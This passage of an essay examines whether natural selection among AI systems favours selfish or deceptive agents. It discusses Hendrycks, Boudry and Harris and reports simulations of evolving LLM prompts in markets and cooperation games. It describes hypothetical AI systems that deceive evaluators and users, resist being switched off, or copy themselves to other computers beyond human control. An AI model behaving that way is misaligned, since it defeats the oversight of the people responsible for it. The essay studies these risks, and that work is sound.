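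Even if the hypothesis is correct, it does not imply that ordinary training turns circuits into individuals. Before an evolutionary transition, selection does not yet act on the whole and so cannot organise the parts, which is why Watson and colleagues rely on forms of learning that need no external teacher. In ordinary training, by contrast, feedback from the whole shapes the parts from the first step, because the loss measures the performance of the whole network and gradient descent adjusts every parameter in response.

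## Selection among AI systems

Lewontin's conditions may hold among the many AI systems that people copy, alter and drop, although they do not hold in the training of a single model. For example, users copy one another's instructions for a model and abandon those that disappoint. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, can therefore become more or less common even if the parameters of its underlying model never change.

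### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, goes through the conditions in turn:

- Variation: companies, armies and private users want different things, so their agents will differ in goals, knowledge and skill at planning.
- Heredity, which he calls retention: developers build new systems from old ones, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data.
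- Differences in fitness: people copy and imitate some systems more than others.

These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks thinks web browsers also evolve this way. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Meeting the conditions shows that selection can occur, but not how strong it is or which traits it favours.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and that AI development lacks the special circumstances in which selection favours altruism. He also argues that competition may weaken human control until natural selection dominates AI development. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

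Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, also counts AI systems as selfish if they help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors. Evidence that AI replaces workers would support a claim that AI systems are selfish in this broad sense, but it would not show that they will deceive their owners or resist being switched off.

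To support that narrower claim, Hendrycks compares an agent instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so he expects it to do better. But this assumes that nobody reacts to the difference. Suppose the law-abiding agent earns 100 and the other would earn 110 if it kept all its customers. If a fifth of them leave because they don't trust it, it earns 88. Which agent spreads depends on what customers, courts and rivals can find out.

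### Breeders and ecosystems

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The selfish machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development may fit a minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that a process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. They compare AI development to domestication, because people choose which systems to keep and can choose docile and obedient ones even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral" and reproduced without supervision could be very dangerous.

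Domestication protects people only from traits they can detect and choose to select against, and breeding can produce unwanted traits, as it did in the caged hens. Harris (2026) analyses a similar risk in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In his model, AI systems design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each system gets. Fitness need not rise, because every system might design a worse successor. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies, fitness approaches the highest reachable value.

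Harris supposes that a system can gain fitness both by being useful and by deceiving the people who evaluate it. If its fitness is the sum of the two gains, selection favours both. For example, a system with 5 points for usefulness and 3 for deception would beat an honest one with 7 for usefulness. Harris suggests that basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement could reduce the risk of selecting for deception.

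But an objective test can also measure the wrong thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models lineages whose members choose between two actions. In each generation, one action succeeds and everyone who chose the other leaves no offspring. If the first action succeeds 70 per cent of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 70 per cent of its members choose it. If agents improve themselves by generating variants and keeping the best, but their test wrongly treats 50 per cent as ideal, the lineage settles at 50 per cent. It then falls, on average, about 8 per cent further behind a lineage at 70 per cent each generation. Generating more variants only makes it reach 50 per cent sooner. Natural selection on actual growth can eventually correct the population, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow.

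Biologists took up the dispute in 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who had helped to define the major transitions, published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS*. They distinguish breeder conditions, where people decide which systems reproduce, from ecosystem conditions, where systems spread or disappear depending on how well they do in their environment. Boudry answered in the same journal that AI was domesticated, not feral, and not yet a Darwinian threat. The three replied that the threat was "too grave to be left to intuition".

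Boudry's "not yet" is compatible with their warning about what could happen later. The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is easier to apply to a particular kind of copying than to the whole industry. A company that chooses which model to release acts as a breeder. When thousands of users copy one another's instructions, each makes a deliberate choice, but nobody chooses the overall result. An agent that could copy itself onto other computers could spread without anyone choosing it.

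### From successful firms to the traits of their systems

Hendrycks infers the traits of agents from competition among the companies and armies that use them. This downward inference can fail because a product may spread for reasons unrelated to its own traits. In his browser example, Microsoft made some websites work only with Internet Explorer and prevented users from removing it, so the browser owed part of its popularity to Microsoft's power.

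Even when customers choose an AI system on its merits, traits they did not choose can spread with it. Suppose two companies each have half the market for AI assistants. One assistant is cheap and sometimes deceives its users, while the other is expensive and honest. If the cheap one's share rises to 60 per cent because of its price, deception becomes more common even though it did not help win customers. Similarly, if dark animals hide better from predators and also happen to be heavier, selection for dark colour raises the average weight as a by-product. A cheap and honest rival could reverse the spread of deception.

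Inheritance is also looser than in animals. A company can retrain its assistant to be honest and keep its customers, whereas zebras cannot choose which traits their foals inherit. Researchers could test whether deception itself helps an assistant to spread by giving similar groups of customers two versions that differ only in how often they deceive, and seeing which version people keep. If they keep the deceptive one, and developers build its successors from it, competition among firms would favour deceptive systems.

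### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection can spread a trait that nobody asked for. Each population had 20 agents, all running the same large language model (LLM), Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

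Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other ignored mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token, a word or piece of a word, that the model wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the team replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The model itself made the alterations, without being told what the market rewarded. In a third condition, the team removed two agents at random each round and copied prompts from randomly chosen agents. The averages over ten runs of each condition were:

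| | Fines for errors | Charges for tokens | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed even though there was no charge for errors. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, so selection for short answers also produced wrong ones. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator". Lande's equation describes the same kind of effect, as when selection for speed lengthened the zebras' legs.

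In the first market, accuracy also rose without selection, from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, this rise could be due to chance, or the model may tend to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them. Selection may therefore not account for the whole rise to 94 per cent in the condition with selection. Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that selection explains the higher accuracy in the first market and both declines in the second, but they could not attribute the first market's greater use of tokens to selection.

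They describe the process as working "above the level of individual agents", because no agent knew the rules or planned the outcome. The experiment still shows ordinary selection among prompts rather than group selection, since each agent survived or went bankrupt on its own and no population competed with another. The result resembles what Hendrycks calls selfish behaviour, although no agent pursued its own interests.

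### Hundreds of agents in small and large groups

Groups mattered more in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The team instructed three models to be either collective-minded or selfish, and had them write strategies for three games and turn those strategies into computer code. In the public goods game, players could pay into a fund that benefited everyone. In the collective-risk game, enough players had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third game, players harvested a shared resource that could run out.

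The team then simulated 512 users, each with a model and one of the two instructions. The users' agents played in random groups of 4 or 64 for 20 rounds. Afterwards, each user compared results with another user chosen at random and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if they had earned more. After 2,000 generations, the averages were as follows, with welfare on a scale from 0 for the worst possible total payoff to 100 for the best:

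| Game | Collective-minded, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective-minded, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why so many users remained collective-minded in groups of 4 in the public goods and shared resource games. Small random groups are more likely than large ones to consist entirely of cooperators, and such groups do well.

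The payoffs of the public goods game make this explanation doubtful. A player who contributes gives up 1 unit, and the group shares 2. In a group of 4, the contributor gets back 0.5, a net loss of 0.5. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back only about 0.03, a net loss of 0.97. Because the groups form at random, contributors are no more likely than anyone else to be grouped with other contributors. In a single round, contributors therefore earn less on average than non-contributors at both group sizes, even though some small groups contain only contributors.

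But the games lasted 20 rounds, and many strategies cooperated only if enough others had just done so. One player's contribution is more likely to keep the others cooperating in a group of 4 than in a larger group, so cooperating may have benefited the individual player. To test this, one could replace one selfish strategy with a collective-minded one and leave its three partners unchanged. If the new strategy earned more than the one it replaced, individual advantage could explain the result. The between-group term of the Price equation would be positive either way.

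In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network while their prompts evolved for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every network and in all three languages tested, although its stability depended heavily on the network.

### When the lowest contributor wins

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied another collective-risk game with five commercial models. Six players each start with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, or 20 each if split equally. If the pool reaches the target, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a fixed probability that they all lose what they have left.

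One model, Qwen3-235B, usually paid 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last. If five partners pay 20 each, the pool then reaches only 118. With a 90 per cent risk of disaster, the expected payoffs are:

| | Qwen3-235B | Each partner |
|---|---|---|
| It pays 2 in the last round | 20 | 20 |
| It pays nothing in the last round | 2.2 | 2.0 |

A model that holds back 2 units loses almost 18, but it still finishes ahead of its partners. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs they had measured to calculate which models would spread if users copied higher earners. In a population of only six agents, all in the same group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. At a 90 per cent risk, the models that selection favoured would reach the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for models chosen at random.

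The result reversed in larger populations. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid exactly its equal share. The switch occurred at only seven or eight agents. When everyone is in one group, payoffs differ only between its members, and the lowest contributor always earns the most. With several groups, agents in groups that reach the target can earn much more than those in groups that fail. But at low risk, selection favoured Qwen3-235B at both population sizes, and the results were not stable under weak selection.

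The 47 per cent therefore measures the effect of selection within a group and is not evidence against selection between groups. Huynh and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Luis Celiktemel and others (2026), in which selecting individual prompts led to defection, while selecting groups of prompts kept them cooperative. Muir's caged hens similarly became more peaceful when he selected whole cages.

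### From simulations to deployed systems

In these simulations, certain rules are enough to spread certain traits, even if no agent seeks to spread. Details such as what the market charges for or how many agents compete can reverse the outcome. A developer could use the simulations to test a payment rule before adopting it.

The three studies cannot show how often real systems meet these conditions. In the arithmetic market, nobody checked the answers unless the rule included a fine, whereas a real customer might abandon a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. Willis and colleagues assume that users know how much others earn, and leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. In all three, selection changed which prompts or models were common but never altered a model's parameters, so the results provide little evidence about whether competition would give future models new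 goals.

Biologists face the same gap between breeding experiments and wild populations. To close this gap for AI, researchers would need records of which agents companies and users copied or dropped, and measurements of the agents' traits taken before those choices. They would also need to know what developers changed between versions, because those changes can make a trait common without selection.

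### Humans and AI as one individual

Paul Rainey, one of the biologists who proposed ecological scaffolding, has suggested that humans and AI could together form a new evolutionary individual. This would be an egalitarian transition, since the partners are unrelated. Many people already rely on AI, but the transition would also require the combination of a person and an AI system to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits as a unit.

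Children do not currently inherit their parents' AI assistants. Suppose half of all parents use an assistant that helps them raise 2.2 children on average, and the other half use one with which they raise 2.0. If the children later choose from whatever companies sell, their parents' success does not affect which assistant becomes common. If each child instead receives a copy of the parents' assistant, including what it has learned about the family, the first assistant's share rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent in one generation. A law or company policy could create this inheritance from outside, much as patches of food gave cells a group life cycle in the scaffolding model.

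The AI system's reproduction would also have to depend on the human's. Mitochondria mostly pass from mother to child, so they usually spread only if the body carrying them reproduces. An assistant that can spread from one family to another could succeed even if it reduced the number of children its users had. Timing is another obstacle. If companies replace their models once a year and human generations last 25 years, developers and customers choose among models 25 times before selection among families has acted once. Even if families passed down their assistants, selection among human-AI pairs could produce little adaptation unless families kept them for far longer than people keep software today.
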